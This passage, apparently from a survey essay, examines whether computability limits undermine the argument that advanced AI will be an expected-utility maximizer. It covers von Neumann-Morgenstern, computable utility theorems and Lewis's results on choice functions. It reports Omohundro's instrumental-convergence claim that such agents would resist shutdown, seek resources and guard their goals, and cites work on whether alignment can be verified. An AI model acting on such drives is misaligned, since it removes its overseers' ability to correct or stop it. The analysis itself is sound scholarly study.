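# Computability limits and the utility-maximizer model of advanced AI

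## The utility-maximizer argument and the meaning of "computable"

Expected-utility theory is the standard mathematical account of choice under uncertainty. An agent assigns a number, called a utility, to every possible outcome. For each option, it adds up the utilities of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, and it chooses the option with the highest total. Economists have long modeled consumers and firms as expected-utility maximizers. Many AI safety researchers model future advanced AI systems the same way, and predict that such systems would choose coherently, gather resources, resist shutdown and guard their goals against change.

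Computability theory studies which problems an algorithm can solve, given as much time as it needs. Since the 1980s, a small group of economists has applied it to their own field. They found that no algorithm can do some of what is described in the theories of rational choice and general equilibrium (a set of prices at which supply meets demand in all markets at once). An AI system is an algorithm running on a machine, so these results raise the question of how much of the safety argument still holds if the ideal agent must be a program.

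### The argument in four premises

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a ten-minute conference talk, made the case with a chess-playing robot. Nobody programs the robot to protect itself. But a robot without power plays no more chess, so a robot capable of seeing this will act to stay on. More hardware means better chess, and a changed goal means less of it. Very little here depends on chess. Spelled out, the reasoning has four premises:

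1. Advanced agents will avoid exploitable patterns of choice.
2. An agent whose choices nobody can exploit chooses as if it maximized expected utility.
3. Maximizers of most utility functions have reason to seek resources, survival and stable goals.
4. Real machines will come close enough to the ideal for premise 3 to apply to them.

In premise 1, an agent is exploited when it loses resources with no compensating benefit by its own values. Omohundro's example is a traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis, and so wastes fuel driving in circles. A rival who notices this can charge a fee for each leg, turning the circle into a money pump. Markets and natural selection penalize only the weaknesses that some competitor already exploits. Omohundro expects a self-improving machine to go further and find and eliminate all its own irrationalities "if it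 is not too expensive in terms of resources", which include computation.

Premise 2 rests on a theorem from the 1940s. Premise 3 is instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals would pursue many of the same means. Omohundro allows a few exceptions, such as an agent whose utility function takes up so much memory that the agent benefits from deleting the unused parts. The claim applies broadly because it requires little knowledge of the machine's goals. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) describes expected-utility maximization as the standard assumption about instrumental rationality in machine learning and AI safety, one compatible with any ranking of final outcomes.

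The argument includes premise 4 because no real machine can be an ideal utility maximizer, as its proponents know. Omohundro (2013), in *Autonomous systems will be approximately rational*, gave the formula for the perfectly rational action and counted the steps in a straightforward calculation of it. With S possible sensations, A possible actions and N moments of time, the count grows as N·Sᴺ·Aᴺ, so real systems must approximate. Omohundro therefore considered systems that approximate full rationality as well as their computing resources allow, and concluded that sufficiently powerful ones still show the same drives, while weaker ones have reason to acquire resources until they can act on them. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, is more guarded. Competition may select for agents that look like maximizers, and reinforcement learning trains agents on an explicit numerical reward, but Levine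 considers the assumption of unbounded compute a serious drawback of the model. Since neither side believes that a real machine is the ideal, a defender of the argument will probably respond to an impossibility theorem by appealing to premise 4.

### One gamble and two readings of utility

The theorem behind premise 2 is the work of the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. It concerns preferences over lotteries, where a lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability for each. It has four axioms:

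- Completeness: the agent can rank any two lotteries, with ties allowed.
- Transitivity: an agent that likes L at least as much as M, and M at least as much as N, likes L at least as much as N.
- Continuity: if M lies strictly between L and N in the ranking, some mixture of L and N is better than M and some other mixture is worse, so no outcome is infinitely good or infinitely bad.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, leaves their ranking unchanged.

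If an agent's preferences satisfy all four conditions, there is a utility function on outcomes such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The function is unique except for the choice of zero point and unit, as with temperature scales.

Suppose the chess robot is indifferent between a guaranteed draw and a gamble that brings a win with probability 0.6 and a loss with probability 0.4. (Continuity guarantees that such a probability exists.) If a win has utility 1 and a loss has utility 0, a draw has utility 0.6. The robot must choose between two openings. The sharp one wins 70 per cent of games and loses the rest, for an expected utility of 0.70. The solid one wins 10 per cent and draws 90 per cent, for 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.64, so the robot plays the sharp opening. The same choice follows from the axioms without utilities. By independence, the robot can replace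 each draw with the gamble it likes equally well, which turns the solid opening into a 64 per cent chance of a win, less than the sharp opening's 70 per cent. A robot that valued a draw at 0.7 would get 0.73 from the solid opening and would choose that instead.

This doesn't require the robot to do the sum. The theorem describes choices as if they maximized expected utility, and many of its users want no more than that. Lopez-Wild (2024), in *A Computable von Neumann-Morgenstern Representation Theorem*, traces this reading to the economist Milton Friedman and the statistician Leonard Savage, who held that the hypothesis should be judged by whether it predicts decisions, whatever goes on in people's heads. Lopez-Wild also quotes the philosopher James Joyce: "No sensible person should ever propose expected utility maximization as a decision procedure." The textbook *Game Theory (Open Access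 textbook with 165 solved exercises)* (2015) says it would make no sense to ask someone for their von Neumann-Morgenstern utility function, a question that nobody could even have conceived before the theorem. On the rival reading, which Lopez-Wild calls mentalist, utilities and probabilities are real parts of the agent's mind, and the agent may calculate with them.

Omohundro needs both readings at different points. The theorem supports only the as-if reading, and he argues separately that a self-modifying machine will write down its utility function explicitly so that its successors keep pursuing the same goals.

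Computability limits affect the two readings differently. If a machine calculates with its utility function, a program must be able to compute the function and the probabilities and carry out the search for the maximum. If the function is only an observer's description, it can be uncomputable, but a program must still produce the machine's choices. If no program can make the choices that a certain utility function requires, no machine fits the description, even on the as-if reading. This last step is an inference from what a program is; Friedman, Savage and Joyce were not addressing it.

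### What programs cannot do

Alan Turing gave the standard formal definition of an algorithm in the 1930s. A Turing machine has a finite table of rules and an unlimited tape. At each step it reads one symbol, writes one, and moves one place. Turing machines can carry out any computation that a modern programming language can express. A function is computable if some Turing machine, given any argument, stops with the correct value on its tape after a finite number of steps, however large.

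Some well-defined functions are not computable. The usual example is the halting problem, which is to determine, given the text of a program and an input, whether the program ever stops on that input. If a program H always got this right, anyone could write a second program, D, that takes the text of a program p and uses H to find out whether p stops on its own text. D then loops forever if H outputs "stops", and stops if H outputs "loops". When D is run on its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what H outputs, so H is wrong about D. This contradicts the assumption that H is always right, so no such H exists.

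Running a program and waiting will confirm that it stops, if it does, but waiting can never confirm that it runs forever. A procedure can start with the guess "loops" and switch to "stops" if the program stops. Its guess changes at most once and ends up correct, but an observer can't always tell when the guess is final. Problems that can be solved this way, by guesses that eventually settle on the correct answer, are called limit computable.

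Many other questions about programs have the same difficulty. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) gives the example of deciding whether a program computes the function that adds one to a number. No algorithm can decide this for every program. Given any program M and input w, we can build a new program that first runs M on w and, if that run finishes, adds one to its own input. The new program computes the function exactly when M stops on w, so an algorithm that could always decide the question would solve the halting problem. Rice's theorem extends this result to every property of what programs compute, except the trivial ones that all programs or none have.

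These results rule out a uniform algorithm, meaning one procedure that works for every case in the class. Each single case still has a computable answer. A given program either stops on a given input or does not, so either a program that just prints "stops" or one that just prints "loops" gives the right answer, even if nobody knows which.

In a more severe kind of failure, even a single case has no computable answer. An example is the number whose nth binary digit is 1 if the nth program in a list of all programs stops on a blank tape, and 0 if it does not. This is one definite number, but no program can produce its digits, because that program would solve the halting problem.

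The distinction matters for AI. Even if no uniform algorithm finds the best option on every menu (the set of options open to the agent on one occasion), a machine could still choose perfectly on every menu it will ever face. But if a particular economy has no computable equilibrium, no program can compute an exact equilibrium for it, though a program may approximate one.

Utilities, probabilities and prices are real numbers, with infinitely many digits, so the definition of "computable" has to be extended to cover them. The paper that introduced Turing's machines was mainly about real numbers that a machine can compute, as Brattka (2016) points out. Turing was less interested in functions on whole numbers, which now dominate the subject. A real number is computable if some program, given any n, returns a fraction within 2⁻ⁿ of it. The square root of 2 and π are both computable. Almost all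 real numbers are not, because there are far more real numbers than programs, but the ones that come up in practice nearly always are.

No single algorithm can tell, for every pair of computable utilities, whether the two are exactly equal. For any program p, let r be 2⁻ⁿ if p stops at step n, and 0 if p never stops. A program can compute r to within 2⁻ᵏ by running p for k steps. If p has stopped by then, r is known exactly, and if not, 0 is close enough. But r equals 0 only if p never stops, so an algorithm that could always tell whether r equals 0 would solve the halting problem. An algorithm can still detect that two utilities differ, when they do, by calculating both more and more precisely until a gap appears. It can also always pick an epsilon-optimal option from a finite menu, meaning one whose utility is within a chosen small margin, epsilon, of the best.

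Mathematicians use two definitions of "computable" for functions on the real numbers. In the first, which comes from the Russian school of constructive mathematics, the function is defined only at computable numbers, and the algorithm takes as input a program that computes the number. In the second, the function is defined at every real number, computable or not. nLab's *computable function (analysis)* describes the algorithm in this case as reading the input to ever higher accuracy and returning the output piece by piece.

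A function that is computable in the latter sense must be continuous, a result that Brattka credits to Émile Borel in 1912. The algorithm has to produce an approximate output after reading finitely many digits, so it cannot handle a jump whose exact location depends on all of them. Under the Russian definition, a computable function can be continuous at every computable number between 0 and 1 and still grow without bound, because the points near which it blows up are uncomputable and so outside its domain.

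Economists and philosophers have proved theorems using both senses of "computable". In *Computability, Definability, and Bounded Rationality*, the economists Richter and Wong study worlds in which people can use only computable prices and quantities. Lopez-Wild works with approximations to all real numbers. A result from one setting does not automatically hold in the other.

A computable problem can still take too long to solve. A problem is tractable if an algorithm can solve it in time that grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem, and a great many computable problems seem to be intractable. With ten sensations, ten actions and ten moments of time, Omohundro's formula takes about 10²¹ steps, which a computer performing 10¹⁸ steps a second finishes in under twenty minutes. With twenty moments, the answer is still computable, but it takes about 2 × 10⁴¹ steps, and the same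 computer needs some six million billion years. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson makes the general point in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) that even ideally rational agents with perfect information about the world will often find it intractable to act as classical economics prescribes.

Lopez-Wild nevertheless prefers to start with computability, partly because it ignores limits on time and memory, so its results hold for arbitrarily powerful machines. This suits arguments about advanced AI, because people can answer the objection that a calculation is too slow by saying that future machines will be faster or will find a shortcut, but they can't answer a proof that no algorithm exists in either of those ways.

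### Computable economics and its reach into AI

Herbert Simon, who won both the Nobel memorial prize in economics and the Turing Award, argued from the 1950s that people do not maximize utility. Because their time and knowledge are limited, they look for an option that is good enough, which Simon called satisficing. He called the broader theory bounded rationality. In 1986 Kenneth Arrow, a founder of general equilibrium theory, conjectured that the next step for economics would be "a more consistent assumption of computability". He expected this assumption to cause trouble because not everything is computable, so rational behaviour would contain an inherently unpredictable element.

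In the same year Alain Lewis set out a full research programme for rebuilding the foundations of economics on computability theory, including work on choice rules that no program can follow. Lewis dropped it a few years later, for reasons that Kao, Ragupathy and colleagues could not determine in *Noncomputability, unpredictability, undecidability & unsolvability in economic & finance theories*. K. Vela Velupillai, who had coined the name "computable economics" in 1983 without knowing of Lewis's programme, continued to work on the subject. Velupillai's *Computable Economics* (1999) reported undecidable choices, uncomputable learning processes and games that no algorithm can play. In *Uncomputability and undecidability in economic theory*, Velupillai (2009) stated that rational choice, if it means maximizing choice, is undecidable. Velupillai takes this as support for Simon, and insists that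 satisficing is a different kind of problem, not a limited form of maximization.

Richter and Wong reached a milder conclusion. In their computable economies, utility functions and consumer demand still exist and the main welfare theorems still hold, but a competitive equilibrium is no longer guaranteed to exist.

Velupillai complained that Lewis's work had made no difference to the routine practice of mathematical economists. It has had little more effect on writing about AI. The closest approach is probably Lopez-Wild's paper, which counts "possibly some algorithms" among the agents that decision theory describes and takes it as obvious that present machine-learning models are computable. But the paper is about the foundations of decision theory and makes no argument about what goals advanced machines will have. AI theorists have separately studied the computability of AIXI, a mathematical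 ideal of a learning and planning agent. For example, *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends AIXI to more general utility functions and investigates how far from computable the result is.

Other papers apply the halting problem and Rice's theorem directly to a different AI safety question, whether a general procedure can verify alignment. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) proves that no algorithm can decide, for an arbitrary AI model, whether its outputs satisfy a given non-trivial standard of alignment. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) draws on the same theorems. A system whose alignment no general procedure can verify may or may not be a utility maximizer. The first result also rules out only a single algorithm that works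 for every model, and Melo and colleagues therefore recommend architectures that guarantee alignment from the start.

Critics of the maximizer model itself usually appeal to slowness or to psychology. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that a strict maximizer would face a combinatorial explosion of possible plans, and infers that such a machine is astronomically unlikely to reach the point where it could exterminate humanity. This inference is too quick, because chess programs beat every human without searching every line of play, and premise 4 covers this case. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) reports that the vast majority of the technical alignment methods in its sample use some form of utility maximization, and calls for boundedly rational models of human values instead. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) goes back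 to Simon, and notes that the literature after him has not treated human computational limits as a lack of intelligence.

None of these works tests the four premises against a theorem by Lewis, Velupillai, or Richter and Wong. The two literatures share a model of the agent but hardly any citations, so most of the links between them have to be inferred from the theorems.

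## Do computable preferences have a computable utility function?

Premise 2 moves from an agent's choices to a utility function that describes them. The classical theorems behind it prove only that such a function exists. Even if the agent is a program, its utility function might be uncomputable, and then neither the agent nor anyone studying it could calculate with the function. Fairly mild conditions rule this out, but they also exclude some preferences that people might want a machine to have.

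### Preferences that a program can confirm

Richter and Wong (1996), in *Computability of Preference, Utility, and Demand*, study a consumer who ranks bundles of goods. A bundle lists the amount of each good as a nonnegative computable number. They assume that if the consumer strictly prefers bundle x to bundle y, then y is not strictly better than x, and every other bundle is strictly worse than x, strictly better than y, or both. These two conditions make the preference a consistent ranking with ties, where two bundles tie if neither is strictly better.

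Richter and Wong call such a preference computable if one algorithm can confirm every strict preference. The algorithm receives programs that compute the amounts in x and y. If x is strictly better, it stops and outputs 1. Otherwise, it may output something else or run forever. A machine can compare two bundles by running the algorithm on (x, y) and (y, x) in parallel. If one bundle is strictly better, one of the runs will eventually output 1. If the bundles tie, the machine may run forever.

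The definition rules out a familiar kind of preference. Suppose a consumer prefers whichever bundle has more bread, and considers wine only when the amounts of bread are exactly equal. One bundle has a bottle of wine and no bread, and the other has r loaves and no wine, where r is, as before, 2⁻ⁿ if a given program stops at step n, and otherwise 0. The bundle with the wine is strictly better exactly when the program never stops, and no algorithm can confirm that for every program that runs forever. More generally, Richter and Wong show that every computable preference is continuous: if x is strictly better than y, it remains so after small enough changes to both.

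They prove that every computable preference on this space has a computable utility function, one that gives x a higher number than y exactly when x is strictly better. Conversely, every computable utility function defines a computable preference. This direction is easier to prove, because a program can always confirm that two options' computable utilities differ when they do.

### Avoiding ties in the proof

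If the utility function didn't have to be computable, the other half would be easy too. There are only countably many computable bundles, because there are only countably many programs, so a method of Georg Cantor's applies. It takes the bundles one at a time and gives each a number above, below, between or equal to the numbers already assigned. But this requires knowing whether the new bundle ties with an earlier one, and Richter and Wong point out that indifference is generally not computable. For instance, it isn't computable if the consumer always prefers more, because one loaf and 1 + r loaves then tie exactly when the program behind r never stops.

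Their proof uses strict preference only:

1. An algorithm builds an endless list of reference bundles, no two of which tie. It adds a bundle only after confirming that the bundle is strictly better or strictly worse than each one already on the list. It also makes sure that whenever x is strictly better than y, some reference bundle lies strictly between them.
2. The algorithm matches the reference bundles, in order of preference, with the fractions between 0 and 1. Cantor's method works here because the list has no ties.
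3. The utility of a bundle x is the greatest lower bound of the numbers belonging to reference bundles strictly better than x, or 1 if nothing is better than x.
4. To calculate this utility, a program searches in parallel for reference bundles that are better than x and for ones that are worse. Each better one gives an upper bound and each worse one a lower bound, and the program stops when the bounds are close enough together.

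If x ties with the reference bundle numbered 0.5, the comparison between them may never finish. But the comparisons with the bundles numbered 0.499 and 0.501 will finish, and they determine the utility of x to within 0.001.

Step 1 requires that whenever one bundle is strictly preferred to another, a third bundle ranks strictly between them. Richter and Wong prove this by repeatedly halving the line segment that joins the two bundles. If no bundle ranked between them, the halving would converge to a bundle where the preference jumps, which continuity forbids.

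But Premise 2 starts from choices, and an observer of choices may have less information than a program that can compare any two bundles. Richter and Wong also consider a shopper who spends all their income at given prices. Suppose the purchases satisfy the Strong Axiom of Revealed Preference, meaning that they never form a cycle, such as picking x when y is affordable, y when z is affordable, and z when x is affordable. Then, for any finite number of observed purchases, some computable utility function accounts for all of them.

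With infinitely many possible budgets this is no longer true. Richter and Wong's example is a shopping rule that Leonid Hurwicz and Richter had published in 1971. A program can follow the rule, which satisfies the Strong Axiom. But the purchases rank a bundle x above another bundle y, and y above every bundle in a sequence that comes arbitrarily close to x. Any utility function that fits these purchases must jump at x, and a computable one cannot. An uncomputable utility function does fit, because there are only countably many bundles to rank. So a program can make consistent choices without having a computable utility function. The theorem doesn't apply to this program because it only picks from budgets, and no program could extend its choices to a ranking of all pairs of bundles.

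### The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem for computable agents

A utility function for bundles represents only their order, so any change to its values that preserves the order works equally well. In expected utility, the sizes of the gaps between values also matter, because they are multiplied by probabilities. Lopez-Wild's computable version of the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem, published in *Synthese* in 2025, supplies a utility function of this kind. The outcomes may form a large space, such as the real numbers or all infinite strings of 0s and 1s, and the agent ranks every probability distribution, or gamble, over them, including continuous ones like the normal distribution. A simple gamble has finitely many outcomes, drawn from a fixed countable list, and its probabilities are all fractions. A program can write a simple gamble down in full, and simple gambles can approximate any other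 gamble.

Lopez-Wild calls a preference "computable continuous" if it meets two conditions:

- Small enough changes never overturn a strict preference.
- For each simple gamble, an algorithm can list everything strictly better and everything strictly worse. Since there are uncountably many gambles, it lists small regions that together cover them.

If an agent's preferences are complete, transitive and computable continuous, and satisfy independence and continuity, then the agent maximizes the expected value of a computable utility function. Lopez-Wild's proof also gives a method for calculating this function from the preferences.

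The classical proof fixes two gambles, R with utility 0 and a better one, S, with utility 1. Any gamble between them ties with exactly one mixture of the two, and its utility is the probability of S in that mixture. The proof shows that this probability exists, but not how to compute it. Lopez-Wild approximates it from below and above. For any fraction q, the mixture that yields S with probability q has utility q and is itself a simple gamble. An algorithm can therefore list the gambles with utility below q by listing everything strictly worse than this mixture, and those with utility above q by listing everything strictly better. For utilities outside 0 to 1, it mixes the gamble with R or S before comparing. For example, a gamble has utility above 2 exactly when an even chance of that gamble or R is better than S.

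The chess robot from the von Neumann-Morgenstern example is indifferent between a draw and a 60 per cent chance of winning, so a direct comparison of the two may never finish. But the robot can confirm that it prefers a draw to a 59 per cent chance of winning and prefers a 61 per cent chance to a draw, and finer comparisons will determine the utility of a draw to any precision. To complete the proof, Lopez-Wild extends the calculation from simple gambles to all gambles, and defines an outcome's utility as the value of getting it for certain.

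Conversely, a computable utility function yields a computable continuous preference if the outcome space is computably compact. This means that an algorithm can take any computable list of open regions that together cover the space and find finitely many that still cover it. The interval from 0 to 1 qualifies, but the real line does not. Lopez-Wild uses compactness to get a computable bound on the utilities. Without such a bound, a tiny probability of an enormous utility could greatly change the estimate of an expected value at any stage of the calculation. Whether the converse holds without compactness is an open question.

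The theorem also assumes that the agent knows the probabilities, as in a casino. Leonard Savage's 1954 theorem derives both probabilities and utilities from preferences among acts whose outcomes have no specified probabilities, which is much closer to the situation of a machine in the world. Savage's theorem still has no computable version, but Lopez-Wild's *Computable Qualitative Probability* proves a result for the probabilities alone. It starts from judgments that one event is at least as likely as another. Suppose these judgments satisfy the standard axioms, an algorithm can list every case where one event is judged strictly more likely than another, and every event with positive probability contains a smaller one that also has positive probability. Then exactly one probability measure fits the judgments, and it is computable. To find the probability of rain, for example, an algorithm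 can divide all the possibilities into 1,000 equally likely parts. If rain is more likely than 612 of them together but less likely than 613, its probability is between 0.612 and 0.613.

A computable Savage theorem will probably need a stronger axiom than Savage used. His axioms permit probabilities that add up correctly for finitely many events but not for infinitely many, such as a lottery that is certain to pick some whole number although each number has probability zero. *Computable Bayesian Epistemology* (Lopez-Wild 2026) proves that no computable probability measure on the spaces probability theorists normally use behaves this way.

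### A counterexample to Debreu's theorem

In 1954 the economist Gérard Debreu proved that continuous preferences on a wide class of spaces have utility functions. *A recursive counterexample to Debreu's theorem* (Bridges and Richman, 1991) showed that the theorem fails in recursive mathematics, where functions must be computable. This seems to contradict Richter and Wong's theorem, though the journal version of their work, *Computable preference and utility* (2000), cites the counterexample.

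The results are compatible because Richter and Wong assume more than Debreu did. They require an algorithm that confirms every strict preference, and their proof uses the straight line between any two bundles, whereas Debreu's theorem also covers spaces with gaps. Any counterexample must violate at least one of these assumptions. The algorithm is probably the more important one, because continuity alone doesn't give a program a way to compare bundles.

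Suppose an agent's ideal amount of some good is c, an uncomputable number between 0 and 1, and the agent always prefers whichever amount is closer to c. This preference is complete, transitive and continuous. If it had a computable utility function, a program could compare the utilities of 0 and 1 to find which half of the interval contains c, then compare two more amounts to find which quarter, and so on to any accuracy. Since c is uncomputable, no such utility function exists. But for the same reason, no program could confirm these preferences, so no machine could reliably act on them.

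Gaps may matter more for real machines, whose options are often separate items such as chess moves or pieces of text. If a program can always determine which of two such items it prefers, or that they tie, Cantor's method gives it a computable utility function whether or not there are gaps.

### Ties that no program can detect

A program cannot always recognize a tie between two options. Suppose option A has utility 0.6 and option B has utility 0.6 + r, where r is 2⁻ⁿ if a program p stops at step n, and 0 if p never stops. The options tie only if p never stops, and no algorithm can detect every such case. Likewise, under Lopez-Wild's definitions, an algorithm can list the simple gambles that do not tie with a given simple gamble, but in general it cannot list the ones that do.

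Suppose that a loss of 0.001 is acceptable. The machine runs p for ten steps. If p stops at step 7, B is better by 2⁻⁷, or about 0.008, and the machine takes B. If p is still running after ten steps, the options differ by at most 2⁻¹¹, or about 0.0005, and the machine can take either. For an acceptable loss of a millionth, twenty steps are enough. In this example the machine could also always take B, which is never worse. Its inability to detect a tie is a problem only if it must report whether it is indifferent.

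A crude margin can still expose the machine to a money pump. Suppose it treats any difference below 0.001 as a tie, and three options have utilities 0.6000, 0.6007 and 0.6014. It will swap the best for the middle one and the middle one for the worst, because it treats each pair as tied. It will then pay a little to get the best one back, and it loses that small amount each time the cycle repeats.

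A better method is to round the utility of each outcome once, to a nearby fraction, and use the rounded values throughout. If the probabilities are also fractions, so are the expected utilities, and a program can always tell whether two fractions are equal. On such gambles the machine satisfies all four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms exactly. It maximizes a slightly different utility function, but if the rounding error is at most 0.0005, the expected utility of its choices under the original function is within 0.001 of the best available. Undetectable ties therefore barely weaken premise 2, since they arise from the infinite precision of real numbers, which a machine doesn't need.

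### Utility over complete worlds

Writers on AI often define utility over entire histories of the world, including infinite ones. In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020), the AI alignment researcher Abram Demski argues that a rational agent need not have a computable utility function of this kind. He criticizes a view called reductive utility, which holds that possible worlds are complete physical configurations of the universe, that an agent's preferences come from a utility function on worlds, and that this function is computable.

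Demski's counterexample is an agent that gets 10 units of utility if it pushes a button on any day and −10 if it never does. A world is an infinite string of digits, with a 1 for the day of the push and a 0 for every other day. A program that reads the string can output 10 when it reaches a 1. But if the string is all 0s, the program can never safely output −10, or even a rough estimate, because a 1 could still follow the digits it has read.

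Infinite strings of 0s and 1s are among Lopez-Wild's examples of suitable outcome spaces, but the theorem doesn't apply here because the preference is not continuous, and therefore not computable continuous. The only world worse than one with a push is the string of all 0s. For any number of days, there is a string that matches it for that long and then contains a push, so an arbitrarily small change to the all-0s string can make it no longer worse.

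Demski keeps the agent's preferences but drops the utility function over complete worlds. He uses a version of decision theory due to Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker, which doesn't require complete worlds. An agent instead assigns probabilities and utilities to events, meaning anything it can have beliefs about. The utility of an event must equal the average utility of the cases it divides into, weighted by their probabilities. To evaluate its situation, the agent with the button needs only a probability that it will ever push the button, which it revises each day.

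Suppose the agent starts with a probability of 1/2 that it will never push, 1/4 that it will push on day 1, 1/8 on day 2, and so on. Its expected utility is then 0. After n days without a push, the probability that it will ever push is 1/(1 + 2ⁿ), so its expected utility is 20/(1 + 2ⁿ) − 10, or about −3.3 after one day and −7.8 after three. Pushing immediately is worth 10, so this agent would do that. These numbers are easy to compute, although the utility function on worlds is not. Demski would go further and base the agent on logical induction, a method for revising beliefs about mathematical and logical claims, but concedes that such an agent could put off pushing forever if delay brought some real benefit.

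In a review of Demski's post, Vanessa Kosoy, who also works on the mathematics of AI alignment, doubted that anyone needs uncomputable utility functions and said she would rather have a thorough theory of the computable ones first. Kosoy also objected that Demski chose a convenient probability distribution. Suppose instead that coin tosses select a random program at the start, and that the agent pushes the button on day n if and only if that program stops after n steps. A computer can calculate the probability of a push on any given day. But the probability that the agent ever pushes the button is Chaitin's constant, Ω, the chance that a random program ever stops, which is a standard example of an uncomputable number. The agent's expected utility is 20Ω − 10, which is also uncomputable. Running more programs for longer gives lower bounds that approach this value, but no program can calculate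 how close they are.

Kosoy's example shows that moving from worlds to events doesn't guarantee computable evaluations. Demski's negative point still holds, since the button preference has no computable utility function on worlds. Goals of this form are not especially unusual. A person might want a machine to ensure that a secret never leaks. This goal gives one utility to the single history without a leak and another to every history with one, whenever the leak occurs.

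A designer can make such goals computable, but only by changing them. If the designer sets a deadline of a million days, a program needs to read only the first million digits. The designer can also discount the future, so that a push on day n has utility 20 × 2⁻ⁿ − 10. After n days without a push, the program can then compute the utility to within 20 × 2⁻ⁿ. But the deadline makes an agent indifferent to what happens after it, and discounting gives an agent a reason to hurry.

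### Consequences for premise 2

When the probabilities are known, premise 2 holds almost unchanged if the agent has to be a program. A machine that satisfies the axioms and can confirm its strict preferences has a computable utility function, and could in principle work out that function from its own comparisons. This lends some support to Omohundro's separate claim that a self-modifying machine will write down its utility function, because it shows that a machine meeting these conditions could do so. Neither Lopez-Wild nor Richter and Wong make this connection. Their theorems also assume coherent preferences, so they give no reason to expect a machine's preferences to be coherent.

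The shopper and the agent with the button show that a program can choose consistently without a computable utility function. This doesn't contradict premise 2 on the as-if reading, which allows the function to be uncomputable. The argument for instrumental convergence doesn't require a computable function either, since it covers maximizers in general and doesn't involve evaluating a particular utility function. This matters most for people who want to infer a machine's goals from its behaviour, because in these cases there is no computable utility function to find.

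A bigger gap concerns probability. Outside casino games and textbook problems, where the probabilities are given, a machine has to form its own, and premise 2 then rests on Savage's theorem or a similar result. Until someone proves a computable version of that theorem, a program might satisfy Savage's axioms and still have probabilities or utilities that no program can compute.

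## Can a program always choose the best option?

A utility function ranks the options, but an agent also has to find the one that ranks highest. Most of the theorems that seem to prove this impossible for a program depend on how the program receives the options, or on the infinite precision of real numbers.

### Choice with a fixed memory

One of these theorems concerns finite automata, weak machines with a fixed number of internal states and no other memory. At each step, a finite automaton reads a symbol from a tape, may print a symbol, and moves the tape at most one place. In *An Impossibility Result Concerning the Theory of Decision-Making* (1967, reprinted 1974), the political scientist Gerald Kramer considered an infinite set of alternatives, no two of which tie. The automaton receives a finite menu of these alternatives as a string of names and must print the name of the best one.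 Kramer proved that no finite automaton can do this for every finite menu.

*Recursive Rational Choice* (Lewis 1981) retells the proof, which relies on the length of the automaton's output. Since the automaton has finitely many states, a name on the tape can affect its state in only finitely many ways, so infinitely many alternatives have names that affect it in the same way. Within this group, each name adds a fixed amount to the length of the output, whatever the other name on the tape. If the automaton picks a over both b and c, it prints the name of a both times, so b and c must add the same amount. Repeating this comparison shows that infinitely many winners have names of the same length. But a finite alphabet has only finitely many strings of any given length, so the automaton must print the same name for different winners.

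A Turing machine avoids this problem because it can store symbols on its tape and read them later. To compare two numbers of a thousand digits each, it copies one onto blank tape and checks it against the other digit by digit. Every real computer has finite memory and is therefore, strictly speaking, a finite automaton. But this limit matters only when the names on the menu are too long for the memory, and a designer can then add more memory.

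### Lewis on representing and realizing choice

Lewis set out to extend Kramer's result to Turing machines and published a revised version of this work as *On effectively computable realizations of choice functions* (1985). The options in the paper are bundles of goods in computable amounts, within a bounded region. A menu is a set of bundles for which a program can decide whether any given bundle belongs. A program can also compute each bundle's utility, and the agent picks the bundles with the highest utility from each menu.

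Lewis distinguishes two things that programs might do with such a choice function:

- They represent it if they can generate the bundles and the menus, compute the utilities, and list the menus and the sets of chosen bundles.
- A program realizes it if it can decide, for any listed menu and any candidate set, whether the candidate is what the agent chooses from that menu.

Lewis's theorem is that programs can represent every choice function of this kind, but no program can realize a non-trivial one on an endless list of different menus. In outline, the proof runs as follows:

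1. Lewis gives each bundle a single code number, built from the programs that compute its amounts. A set of bundles then becomes a set of numbers.
2. The chosen bundles all lie in a bounded region, so their codes stand for points in a bounded interval.
3. Results by the mathematician Norman Shapiro imply that no program can decide which numbers are codes of chosen bundles.
4. A program that could match menus with choices could also decide this, so no such program exists.

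In a sequel, *Relatively Recursive Rational Choice*, Lewis (1981) argued that the problem is harder than the halting problem, because even a machine that could look up whether any given program stops could not solve it. In *On Turing Degrees of Walrasian Models and a General Impossibility Result*, Lewis (1987) gave the same lower bound and noted that it is exactly how hard it is to tell whether a program stops on every input.

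This suggests that the theorem is probably about how hard it is to recognize a bundle from its code, a difficulty that exists before anyone chooses anything. A program computes a real number only if it returns an approximation for every degree of precision, so recognizing such programs requires knowing whether they stop on every input. The 1981 proof supports this reading. It includes a lemma that each chosen set is decidable, yet it relies on a union of finitely many such sets being undecidable. A finite union of decidable sets is decidable, so both can be true only if the lemma covers just the programs that do compute real numbers, while the theorem covers all programs.

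Lewis's standard for realization is also very strict. Suppose a shopper always spends half of their income on bread. A program can calculate the amount of bread from the price and the income, to any precision. But no program can decide, for every amount y, whether the shopper buys exactly y, because y might exceed the correct amount by the number r from the earlier examples, which is 0 only if a given program never stops. The shopper's rule is therefore usable, but no program can realize it in Lewis's sense. This problem doesn't arise for functions on whole numbers, because a program that calculates such a function can also decide whether a proposed value is correct.

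Lewis warned that it would be "an incorrect inference" to conclude that rational choice does not exist as a model of economic behaviour. Other definitions of realization were possible, and Lewis preferred to read the theorem to mean that a list of menus and a list of choices do not contain enough information for a Turing machine to match them up.

### Listed menus and described menus

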